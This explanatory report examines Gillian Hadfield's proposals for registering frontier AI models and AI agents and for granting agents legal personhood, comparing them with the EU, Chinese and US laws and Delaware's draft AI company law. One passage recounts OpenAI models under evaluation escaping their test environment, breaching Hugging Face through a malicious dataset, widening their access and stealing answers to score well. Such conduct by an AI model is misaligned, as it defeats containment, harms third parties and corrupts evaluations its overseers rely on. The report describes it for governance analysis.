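# Gillian Hadfield's legal infrastructure agenda for governing AI models and AI agents

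## What is legal infrastructure, and why register frontier AI models?

Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law, economics and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that governments need new institutions and processes for writing and enforcing rules on AI. Most other proposals for governing AI concern the content of the rules, such as which tests a model must pass or which uses a legislature should ban. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) combines three proposals she had made separately. Developers would register their most advanced "frontier" models with the government. AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on general instructions, would carry a registered identity. Licensed private companies would compete to do part of the regulator's work. Hadfield posted the paper as a preprint on 1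 February 2026 and published it that July in the journal PNAS, in a special feature called "At the Boundary: Law and AI". Some of its statements about the technology date from her mid-2025 draft.

Hadfield uses "legal infrastructure" to mean the rules, institutions and processes through which a society produces its substantive rules and puts them into effect. She adopted the term in a 2012 article, "Legal Infrastructure and the New Economy", for all the actors, markets, norms and institutions behind legal outcomes. Her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World* addressed the problem of making law for a fast-moving, complex and global economy. In *AI safety and governance*, on her website, she contrasts this work with the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which she cites as an example of setting specific standards for how AI behaves.

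For example, a law that caps exhaust emissions sets a standard for cars, while a registration law gives every car a unique identification number and requires the owner to record it with a motor vehicle department, without changing the car itself. Registration lets the police trace a stolen car and a manufacturer find the owners of a faulty batch. It also gives a legislature that later wants emissions tests a list of the cars to test.

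Hadfield borrows the term "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott. It means how well a state can identify the people and things it governs. Early states mapped landholdings to tax them, and the Qin dynasty in China began imposing legal surnames in the fourth century BCE. Today doctors, companies, pesticides, medical devices and share offerings are all registered. Hadfield observes that nobody in the United States has to register an AI model, although the company that builds it registers as a business and a medical device containing AI goes on the device register.

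### The dispute over "normal technology"

The paper starts from the premise that transformative AI is not "normal technology". The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though both were transformative, and they oppose treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Hadfield responds that if AI develops as the people building and funding it expect, it will disrupt the methods of regulation themselves, change how firms and public bodies make economic decisions, and bring autonomous agents into markets where they have no legal standing.

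In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the other side's position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine the pace of AI's effects. They think existing institutions keep society steady through the change but need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

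The two camps therefore disagree less than the slogan suggests, since both want new institutions and better evidence. They still differ in practice, because Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If the models do, a register of them will probably help less than banks, hospitals and software that can withstand their misuse. The case for a registry hardly depends on AI being anything other than a normal technology. Hadfield compares AI with electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it, and which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a normal technology.

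### Why governments cannot see frontier models

On Hadfield's account, AI systems were easy enough to identify and understand until large language models changed that in late 2022. Before then, each system had a narrow purpose and an identifiable business behind it. A bank used one to score loan applicants, for example, and a hospital used another to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, could therefore treat AI much as older law treats product safety.

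One reason to register frontier AI models is that they are general-purpose. No regulator can list all the uses of a model that writes code, gives advice and runs other software, and companies also sell the model itself as a product. Rules for particular applications may therefore miss problems in the underlying model.

No one can predict from theory what a model will do. Programmers write conventional software, even software as complex as an aircraft's autopilot, so they can trace a failure to the code that caused it. A learning algorithm finds a model's operations by trial and error, and new capabilities have appeared as developers made models larger. In an experiment Hadfield cites, researchers trained an existing model further on insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also advised people who were unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman.

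Private companies hold the limited knowledge that exists about frontier models. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, and a patent obliges the inventor to publish how an invention works, but frontier developers rely on trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. Training a model costs tens of millions of dollars, so academic researchers cannot build their own copies to experiment on. Even the makers of "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often keep their data and methods private.

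Governments thus know roughly what the companies choose to tell them, and the experts disagree. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks the idea is ridiculous. Hadfield argues that governments do not need to settle this disagreement to see the value of finding out more. However, compulsory disclosure through a registry could only give governments information the companies already have, and by Hadfield's own account the companies do not know why their models behave as they do.

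### How the registry would work

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) first proposed the registry in July 2023. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company. Hadfield had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018. A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, worked out the details. Her 2026 paper changed a few of them.

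A threshold decides who must register. The 2023 proposal put it near and slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hadfield stresses that this was never an estimate of where danger begins. It marked the edge of what governments knew, and she expected it to move. McKernon and colleagues offered numbers intended to sit just above every model released before January 2024. A developer would register a model that met any one of these conditions:

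- at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning those the model uses while running;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field such as biological sequences, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or if the model had demonstrably made dangerous work in such a field easier.

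The developer registers a model before giving the public access to it. It reports the computing power it used, the amount and sources of the training data, the number of parameters, the tests it ran and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. It does not have to hand over the model or the data, run any particular test or meet any standard. Under the 2024 scheme, it would review its entries twice a year and file a complete new entry when a version exceeded the best of its "family" by about 20 percent in size, computing power or data.

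All this would go to the government in confidence, and the public would get only a searchable list of which models have valid registrations. The 2023 proposal contrasts this with the EU's draft law at the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield compares it to tax, where officials see commercial details that competitors do not. She also wants the registry's staff to give the government its own expertise, from which a specialised agency could later grow.

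Businesses would have to check the registry before buying the services of a frontier model, much as employers in the United States face penalties if they do not check that a new worker may legally work there. Hadfield and colleagues first wanted to ban everyone, including private individuals, from using unregistered models. McKernon and colleagues thought that prosecuting every member of the public who used one would be a poor use of public money, and the 2026 paper describes penalties for commercial purchasers. Requiring businesses to check would spread enforcement across thousands of companies that want to avoid penalties. It would also give foreign developers a reason to register, because otherwise they would lose their business customers in the country.

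The buyer's duty gives the government what Hadfield calls an off-switch. If one company discloses a dangerous ability that its rivals have not yet looked for in their own models, the government could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and every business that checks would have to stop using them. In the 2023 text, de-registration was only a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure.

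This addition is hard to reconcile with the promise of a registry without requirements. McKernon and colleagues distinguish a licence from a mandatory standard partly by the power to take a product off the market, and they advise against building licensing into the registry. A registry that can suspend a model because of its risks has that power. Before first using it, a government would need substantive rules on how much risk justifies suspension, what evidence is required, and how a developer could appeal. Hadfield's paper does not propose such rules.

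### Is it feasible?

The most detailed critique of the registry is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford (2024). They examined whether the technology and agencies needed for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing exist. Cuéllar, who co-proposed the registry, is also a co-author of the paper.

Their first doubts concern the threshold for deciding which models must be registered. Researchers have no agreed way to measure a model's potential for catastrophe, and computing power and model size become less reliable proxies as smaller models catch up. Users can also add abilities after release through further training, better prompts or extra software. Companies may design around any threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip just below the limit. The problem is less serious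 if the threshold reflects what regulators don't know, as Hadfield argues, because a badly placed threshold then mainly deprives them of information and affects safety only indirectly. A small model with a surprising ability would still escape notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid this problem by writing statutes for large AI developers instead of for particular models or uses. Officials would not have to decide which models count, but the law would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

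Verification is the harder problem. Guha and colleagues point out that officials can check some of a developer's claims only through in-depth audits, which they may lack the authority and staff to conduct. They compare this to clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a federal database. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials violated the reporting rules, but officials avoided imposing any of the penalties for late reports, which could reach thousands of dollars a day. Unlike the trials database, Hadfield's registry gives developers a commercial reason to sign up, because unregistered developers lose customers. But buyers can confirm only that a registration is valid, not that the confidential disclosure behind it is complete. The scheme therefore still depends on inspectors and fines to keep disclosures honest, and that kind of enforcement failed for the trials database.

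Other objections are weaker against a registry limited to frontier models. Guha and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, already held more than 120,000 of them, enough to overwhelm an agency if even a small share had to be registered. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so this problem would arise if the threshold for registration were lowered. They also warn that paperwork could slow academic and open-source researchers, who have produced much of the public knowledge about large models.

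Guha and colleagues grant that registration has uses. It gives each system a fixed name, so officials can tell whether two reports of harm concern the same model, and there is some evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. Hadfield cites their article and agrees that governments must weigh the burden of disclosure against its benefits, but replies that she wants only a minimum on which to build later regulation. That does not fully answer their point that registration's benefit is clearest when it serves a decision the government has to make, because "later regulation" is not a specific decision. Their first recommendation, a system for reporting harmful incidents, would supply such a decision.

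### Open design questions

Hadfield leaves several choices open, including how often a buyer must check a model's registration. If buyers checked only when signing the contract, suspension would be slow. She suggests that software might verify a model's status each time a customer's program sends it a request. Suspension would then take effect within seconds, but a fault in the registry, or an attack on it, could stop every business that relied on a registered model. McKernon and colleagues propose digital certificates like those used to authenticate secure websites, which would at least let buyers verify a model without access to the full registry.

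The register also leaves out models that developers use only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about, because the duty to register begins with public release. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model could do harm before release, through a leak or a loss of control during testing. They favour earlier oversight in the long run, but judge that requiring it now would demand too much of governments and companies.

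Hadfield leaves open whether a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, without buying anything, should have to check that the model is registered. She treats the matter as not yet pressing because open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the frontier. Larger ones have since been released. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters in total. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so the two can't be compared exactly, but the best open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and would have to register under the 2023 threshold. Under the 2024 numbers, registration would depend on training compute and active parameters, which can't be worked out from a model's total parameter count.

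Suspension is least effective for models whose weights are public. When someone finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, its developer can cut off access. Once the weights are public, McKernon and colleagues explain, there is no single point at which to do so. Suspension could still bind cloud companies that host the model and firms that sell services built on it, but it would not affect copies on private machines or abroad.

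### What existing laws already do

Several governments now collect information about advanced models, and some can halt one. The table sets their measures, as enacted, beside Hadfield's plan.

| Measure | Disclosure to government | Duty on buyers to check | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's registry | Before public release | Yes, for commercial buyers | Yes, by suspending registration |
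| China's algorithm registry and related rules | Within ten days of launch | No, but app stores must check | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Notice of the largest models; documentation on request | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | No | No, fines only |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Serious incidents | No | No, fines only |
| US executive order (2023, repealed 2025) | Notice of large training runs; safety test results | No | No |

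China comes closest to Hadfield's full design, though its aims differ. It announced its registry in 2021, and McKernon and colleagues describe the main purpose as managing the effect of algorithms on public opinion. Providers file their name, the field of application and an assessment of their own system. China's 2023 rules on synthetic content also require app stores to verify these filings, which is similar to Hadfield's buyer's duty. Regulators can order a generative AI service to suspend operation.

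The EU's AI Act similarly allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but without imposing a duty on buyers. Developers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 2024 report's figure. The Act's separate registration requirement covers systems for high-risk uses such as law enforcement and education.

The California and New York laws resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach because their heaviest duties fall on large developers, which must publish their safety plans. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also requires summaries of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. It therefore addresses some risks that arise before release, a period Hadfield's registry would miss. New York's law, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours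 to report a serious incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

At the federal level, President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, until President Trump repealed it in January 2025. The White House has since proposed vetting models before release. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that a government certificate would give false security because developers cannot predict their own models' failures, and that established companies can absorb the cost of approval more easily than start-ups. A registry that certifies nothing avoids most of that criticism. The criticism would apply again if officials had an off-switch, the power to suspend a model's registration, and came to treat an unsuspended registration as a sign that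 a model was safe.

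## How would registration make someone answerable for an AI agent?

Hadfield's second register is for AI agents, and it would serve courts more than regulators. Anyone who sues has to know whom to name, where to deliver the papers that start the case, and which court has jurisdiction (legal authority) over the defendant. For an individual, a legal name and a home address usually answer all three questions. A company has no home, so states require it to register its name, an address and a "registered agent", a person or firm (not an AI agent) that accepts legal papers for it. As Hadfield points out, a claimant can then sue the company without tracing its shareholders.

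AI agents have no equivalent. This hardly mattered in mid-2025, when agents such as OpenAI's Operator needed the user to enter a name and card details for every purchase. At the time, Hadfield called the feasibility of more independent agents a "question mark". By April 2026, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), agents were running real transactions and passing work to sub-agents across company boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) gives examples of agents booking travel, moving money and running a cafe.

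### How the register would work

Hadfield leaves legislatures to decide who pays when an agent causes a loss. They might make either the user or the developer of the underlying model strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. In either case, the law would have to give each agent a public, durable and traceable identity, and record a person or company that answers for it. As with frontier models, trading partners would have to check the registration, and the government could revoke it if the agent broke the rules. Hadfield also considers allowing lawsuits against agents themselves, which would require a register too.

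Much of the technical groundwork comes from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote. The paper uses the term "identity binding" for establishing who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when someone needs it for legal action, much as internet providers share customer details with criminal investigators. An "agent ID" would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as certification of which tools the agent can use or how much human oversight it works under.

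Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a cryptographic key to prove that the identifier is its own. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a national system built in China. The owner proves their identity once and then registers a public key for each agent. The agent keeps the matching private key and signs its actions with it, so a service can check the signature on each request it receives. If the service checks every request, cancelling an agent's registration takes effect at the agent's next request.

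A newer design came out of an August 2026 workshop that Hadfield hosted with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) compare its pseudonymous identifiers to licence plates, which mean little in themselves but let a registry find the responsible person. The registry would also hold an "agent profile" with four kinds of information:

- the models the agent runs on, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent;
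- the person or company the agent acts for;
- what the agent may do, and who approved it;
- details that depend on the business, such as what the agent is trying to achieve.

A counterparty could ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile before a large transfer of money, for example. These checks are optional, whereas Hadfield's own paper proposes a legal duty to check.

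### A broken supply contract

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, proposed testing whether an advanced agent could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Hadfield notes that the agent might have to research products, sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and hire people. Suppose it orders 5,000 lamps at $12 each, payable on delivery, but then finds cheaper ones and cancels after the supplier has made the lamps.

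Without a registry, the supplier is left with up to $60,000 of unsold lamps and has only a shop name and an email address to identify the user. The retail platform or a payment company may know who opened the account, but may refuse to disclose it without a court order. In many American courts, the supplier could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to order disclosure, but it would have to pay lawyers before knowing whether the user had any money or lived in the country. Chan and colleagues point out that some online services know their customers only by a pseudonym. In that case, even a court order might not reveal who the user is.

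With Hadfield's registry, the supplier's software looks up the agent before accepting the order. It finds a valid registration, the name of the user's company and an address for legal papers. When the agent cancels, the supplier knows whom to sue and where. The supplier must still prove that this agent placed the order, which a signed message would help to do. It must also prove that the order binds the user, and an agent profile would help with that. If the profile limited the agent to orders of up to $20,000, the supplier would have known to ask for approval first.

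The supplier could still lose. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and that people usually answer for those acting on their behalf only within the authority they gave or appeared to give. An instruction as open as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority unclear. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect new liability rules to be necessary. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). However, a claimant can benefit from that rule only after finding the defendant. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still sees important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

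### One agent or thousands?

AI agents are harder to count than companies because the same agent can run as thousands of copies at once. Chan and colleagues would give an identifier to each "instance", meaning a model running for a particular user with its own tools, memory and history. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce an identity's uniqueness without tying it to particular hardware. Agents can also split, merge and create sub-agents, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want an identity system to track these relationships, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

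The number of agents matters little to the lamp supplier if every copy and sub-agent can be traced to the same user, because the supplier can sue that user. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that share their parent's connection software inherit the parent's link to the owner. Tracing is harder when a chain of agents runs across several companies. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it has, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying this over several steps.

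How agents are counted matters much more for revocation. If an agency cancels one agent's registration, the user could start an identical copy under a new identifier. Revocation would have little effect unless it applied to the user or to every agent built the same way.

Records of past conduct raise a similar problem. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach of contract should blacklist an agent permanently, and whether agents should be able to trade their records. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify them. One private scheme, the blockchain registration standard ERC-8004, already comes close to allowing such trades. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the standard makes each agent a transferable token. A buyer could presumably acquire an agent with a good reputation.

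### Cost and privacy

Many businesses would have to reorganise their systems before they could register their agents. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 percent of organisations give agents their own identities. The others let agents share access keys or use employees' credentials. Counterparties would bear the burden of checking, and people might have to prove that they are not AI agents. The Chinese system limits the burden on owners by verifying each owner only once, however many agents they have.

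Publishing the name of every agent's owner would expose people who use agents for private matters, such as buying medicine. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could threaten personal safety and hinder whistleblowing, and that attackers could use leaked activity logs to pick valuable targets. Pseudonyms would help, but whoever runs the registry would still hold a list matching them to names, which would be valuable to thieves. China's system divides this information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the owners are but not which agents they have, and the State Information Center can link an agent only to a pseudonym. An investigator therefore has to compel both agencies to identify an agent's owner. A state with power over both can identify anyone, as He and colleagues, some of whom work for bodies involved in the system, concede.

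Following an approach from company law, Hadfield's public register could instead list a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the user, without naming the user. Courts would still need some way to reach the user's money.

### Why would a wrongdoer register?

Hadfield relies on the duty to check, which would deprive an unregistered agent of most of its economic value. But the duty works only when a business knows it is dealing with an agent. An agent that shops through its user's account can look like any other customer, and tests meant to tell people from software are unreliable. Chan and colleagues accept that a website that serves both ordinary programs and agents may find it hard to demand identifiers. A fraudster could also steal an identifier, or register an agent in the name of someone with no money.

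An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, is a harder case for registration. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recounted in Fortune (2026) that the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to score well by stealing the answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing, then gave themselves wider access. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

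Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion and that the company reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's logs showed what the attackers did, and it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know whose. That information came from OpenAI, whose security team had noticed its models' unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Cameron's *The five-day gap* dates the detection to 16 July and OpenAI's admission to 21 July.

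A registry would probably have changed very little. The models were intruders, and none of the reported steps involved a deal in which a counterparty might have checked their registration. OpenAI was also running them in a test, so it would have had no reason to register them as trading agents. If OpenAI's network had attached an identifier to everything its agents sent out, Hugging Face might have learned sooner that OpenAI was the source. But the models had already escaped one set of controls and might have avoided the identifier too.

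A duty to report incidents fits the case better. Toner argues that no existing policy on frontier AI risks would have required anyone to tell the public or the government about the attack, but the Institute for Law & AI considers it unclear whether the breach counted as a "critical safety incident" under the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Once OpenAI came forward, there was a potential defendant under ordinary law. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining how the AI works, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

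Registration is more useful against a rogue agent that needs something from a legitimate business. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu suggest stricter checks before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological materials. An agent that hid its identity would have trouble passing these checks. They acknowledge, however, that an agent denied access to banking might use cryptocurrency instead.

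### Should the register be public or private?

Hadfield argues that private identity schemes can't replace a public one because they govern only their members and the parties to a transaction. If the retail agent copied another firm's trademark, that firm would have no contract with the agent and might not belong to the agent's scheme. Competing private schemes could also divide the market.

ERC-8004 shows what can go wrong when anyone can register cheaply and nobody checks the registrations. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that feedback on ERC-8004 agents came from only 21,872 blockchain addresses, equal to 7 percent of the number that had registered agents. It concludes that the registries prove a record exists but not that it means anything. Unchecked registration has this weakness whoever runs the registry. A private registry could verify its customers as banks do, but private checks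 can fail too. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing the checks it claimed. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it did not.

Alan Chan, that paper's lead author, thinks private companies will build most of this infrastructure because it makes their products more useful. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, he finds that governments are clearly needed only to let agents' software verify official IDs. Otherwise, he would have them monitor whether private systems are secure, fair to all agents and compatible with one another. His argument is persuasive for agents whose owners want customers, but less so for the trademark owner, who has no say in which scheme the agent uses. Hadfield has moved some way towards Chan's view, since the August design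 could start with industry adoption and no new law. Only a legislature can compel everyone to join a registry, though a court could order a private one to open its records.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a voluntary register with three tiers that would attract members with rewards. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records defined attributes and provides legal protections in return. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available to pay claims, and a standard contract for resolving disputes. The bond would help the lamp supplier if the user had disappeared or gone bankrupt. Werbach also expects the register's information to make insurance for agents possible, so the system could sustain itself without government mandates. Owners who plan to cheat would have the least interest in these rewards.

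The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on common technical standards through its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists the initiative's three areas of work as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation. A related NIST paper on agent identity sets out five areas of focus, but Otsuka and colleagues found no guidance in it on how to implement them. A bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would direct NIST to identify standards for authenticating agents to online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes "traceable identity" among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

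None of these measures requires anyone to register an agent. China planned to launch its identity system in the third quarter of 2026, but its design lets services accept requests from agents without credentials. The closest requirement in enacted law is the EU's register of high-risk AI systems, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes as a first step towards registering agents. The register records that a system exists and who provides it. Even if the retail agent counted as high-risk, the lamp supplier would learn which company made the software, but not which customer had sent the agent to trade.

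## Should an AI agent be a legal person?

An agent register would let the lamp supplier find out which user to sue. If the agent were a legal person, the supplier would sue the agent itself. The agent would own the money it traded with and owe payment under the supply contract, and a court could seize its assets to satisfy a judgment. Legal personhood in this sense doesn't depend on whether the agent is conscious or has moral worth. Companies have it, and Hadfield traces the idea back to the municipalities of the Roman Republic.

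Personhood usually comes with limited liability, which means the owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the entity's debts. But the law can separate the two. In most American states, a claimant can sue an ordinary partnership in its own name, and the partners still have to pay what the partnership cannot.

### Hadfield's comparison with companies

Hadfield does not propose making agents legal persons now. She sees "a reasonable chance" that, if agents become as independent as their developers intend, markets and courts will work properly only if agents can sue and be sued directly. Legislatures would have to grant that status deliberately, and they would need a register that links each agent to its own assets, rights and obligations.

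She thinks the law might move this way for the same reasons it recognised companies. When several people trade together, tracing every deal to the individuals behind it is expensive. Outsiders rarely know how the participants have divided responsibility among themselves. It can also seem unreasonable to make one participant pay for another's unforeseeable actions. A company solves these problems by having its own name and assets.

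An AI agent could raise all three problems at once. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers crimes that agents commit inadvertently on a computer network. The user is at best vaguely aware of what happened, and it is unclear which developers should answer for which of the agents' actions. The comparison with companies is weaker for an agent that works for one user, like the one that ordered the lamps. A register would make that agent easy to trace, and the main remaining argument for personhood is that the user could not foresee or control what it did.

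Hadfield writes that, in addition to a register, personhood would require agents to hold assets or insurance to meet claims against them. She says the law could also impose duties among the agent, its user and the developer of the underlying model, much as company law requires directors to act loyally and gives shareholders a vote on some decisions. She does not specify how much money an agent should hold or what the duties should be.

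### Who would pay the other $900,000?

Hadfield and Koh compare making an AI agent a legal person with making a registered person or company liable for everything the agent does. They expect either approach to change how developers design agents and how users deploy them, but they do not choose between the two.

Suppose an agent holds $100,000 and causes $1 million of harm to a business it has never dealt with. The agent's money covers the first $100,000, and the liability rule determines who bears the remaining $900,000.

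| Rule | Who bears the other $900,000 |
|---|---|
| The user is strictly liable | The user, or the victim if the user cannot pay |
| The developer is strictly liable | The developer, which would probably raise its prices |
| The agent is a person with limited liability and no capital rule | The victim |
| The agent is a person and must carry at least $900,000 of insurance | The insurer, which recovers its costs through premiums |

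Strict liability encourages users and developers to prevent harm, but only as far as they can. Hadfield and Koh think it is unclear whether users will have reliable ways to limit what an agent can do. They also note that even strict product liability now has exceptions for harm that the manufacturer could not foresee, so a rule that made users liable for all the harm their agents cause might also become less strict over time. Developers can act on the incentive more than most users can, because they can at least change the model.

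Personhood with no capital rule creates the worst incentives. Suppose the agent's owner can choose a strategy with an even chance of earning $400,000 or causing the $1 million of harm. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the strategy loses $300,000 on average. But the owner can lose only the $100,000 in the agent's account, so the owner gains $150,000 on average.

Compulsory insurance would correct this if insurers could price the risk. A fair premium for covering the other $900,000 would be $450,000, and the strategy would no longer be worth trying. But insurers rely on records of past claims, which are a poor guide to models that behave unpredictably. Early policies would probably be expensive or have low limits, and victims would bear any loss above the limit.

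An owner may already be able to get much of this protection from an ordinary limited liability company (LLC). In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2021) credits the law professor Shawn Bayern with showing in 2014 that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of an LLC. A law on AI personhood could therefore leave victims better off than they are now if it required more capital than ordinary company law does.

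### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, has drafted such a law. Chapter 81 of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent manages without routine human supervision. The company would be the legal person, able to own property, sue and be sued. The agent would be its manager, and the owner could replace the agent. This avoids the difficulty of counting agents, because a claimant would sue one registered company however many copies of the software it runs.

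Each AIC has a single owner, called its member, which can be an individual or a Delaware company but not another AIC. The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", meaning that it can continue in business, has enough capital for its work and can pay its debts on time. The AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

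The member does not owe the AIC's debts simply because it owns the company. The member becomes liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. If the AIC lacked adequate capital when it caused the harm, a claimant can also argue that the AIC was merely the member's instrument.

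The draft is ambiguous about whether the member owes the missing $900,000 when an AIC with $100,000 has a $1 million judgment against it. One section makes the AIC solely responsible for its debts. Another requires the member to add capital whenever the AIC needs it, and creditors can enforce that duty. An AIC in this position is clearly not adequately capitalised, so on a literal reading the member would owe the $900,000 plus the minimum capital, which would defeat much of the purpose of limited liability. A court might read the duty more narrowly.

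Law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*. The newsletter The Innovation Attorney suggests that courts elsewhere might refuse to honour the protection when one of their own residents sues.

AICs would at first exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can exempt companies from particular rules. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. The sandbox would run for 30 months, and each test could last at most 24 months. Only Delaware entities could apply, so the member might itself be a company with few assets. However, applicants would have to prove that they too have adequate capital and swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent.

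An AIC could trade only with organisations during the trial, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. Suleyman's retail agent could buy lamps but not sell them to ordinary shoppers. Before any deal, the AIC would have to disclose its registration number, its member's contact details and the date the test ends. By going ahead, a business would consent to Delaware jurisdiction. Only the state's Court of Chancery could hear a dispute, so a lamp supplier in Ohio would have to sue there. The victim in the $1 million example would not have consented, because it never traded with the agent.

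The official in charge could suspend a company's participation immediately and order its AIC dissolved. Reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, or conduct harmful to Delaware's interests, would be enough. The company could appeal to the sandbox committee but not to a court.

The draft does not mention Hadfield's paper, but it overlaps with much of what she thinks personhood would need.

| Hadfield's paper | Delaware's draft |
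|---|---|
| A public register of agents | A public certificate naming the AIC, its member and its registered agent |
| Assets or insurance | Minimum capital; insurance is optional |
| Duties between agent and user | The member owes the AIC loyalty and care; the agent must follow the operating agreement and record its actions |
| Duties for the model's developer | None |
| An off-switch | Suspension and dissolution, but trading partners have no duty to check |

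Most of what the state learned would stay confidential. Officials could share the records that companies submit to the sandbox with other agencies, but the records would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. This would make the trial less useful as evidence to other legislatures, which would depend on what the committee chose to publish.

### Who is behind the bill, and who opposes it?

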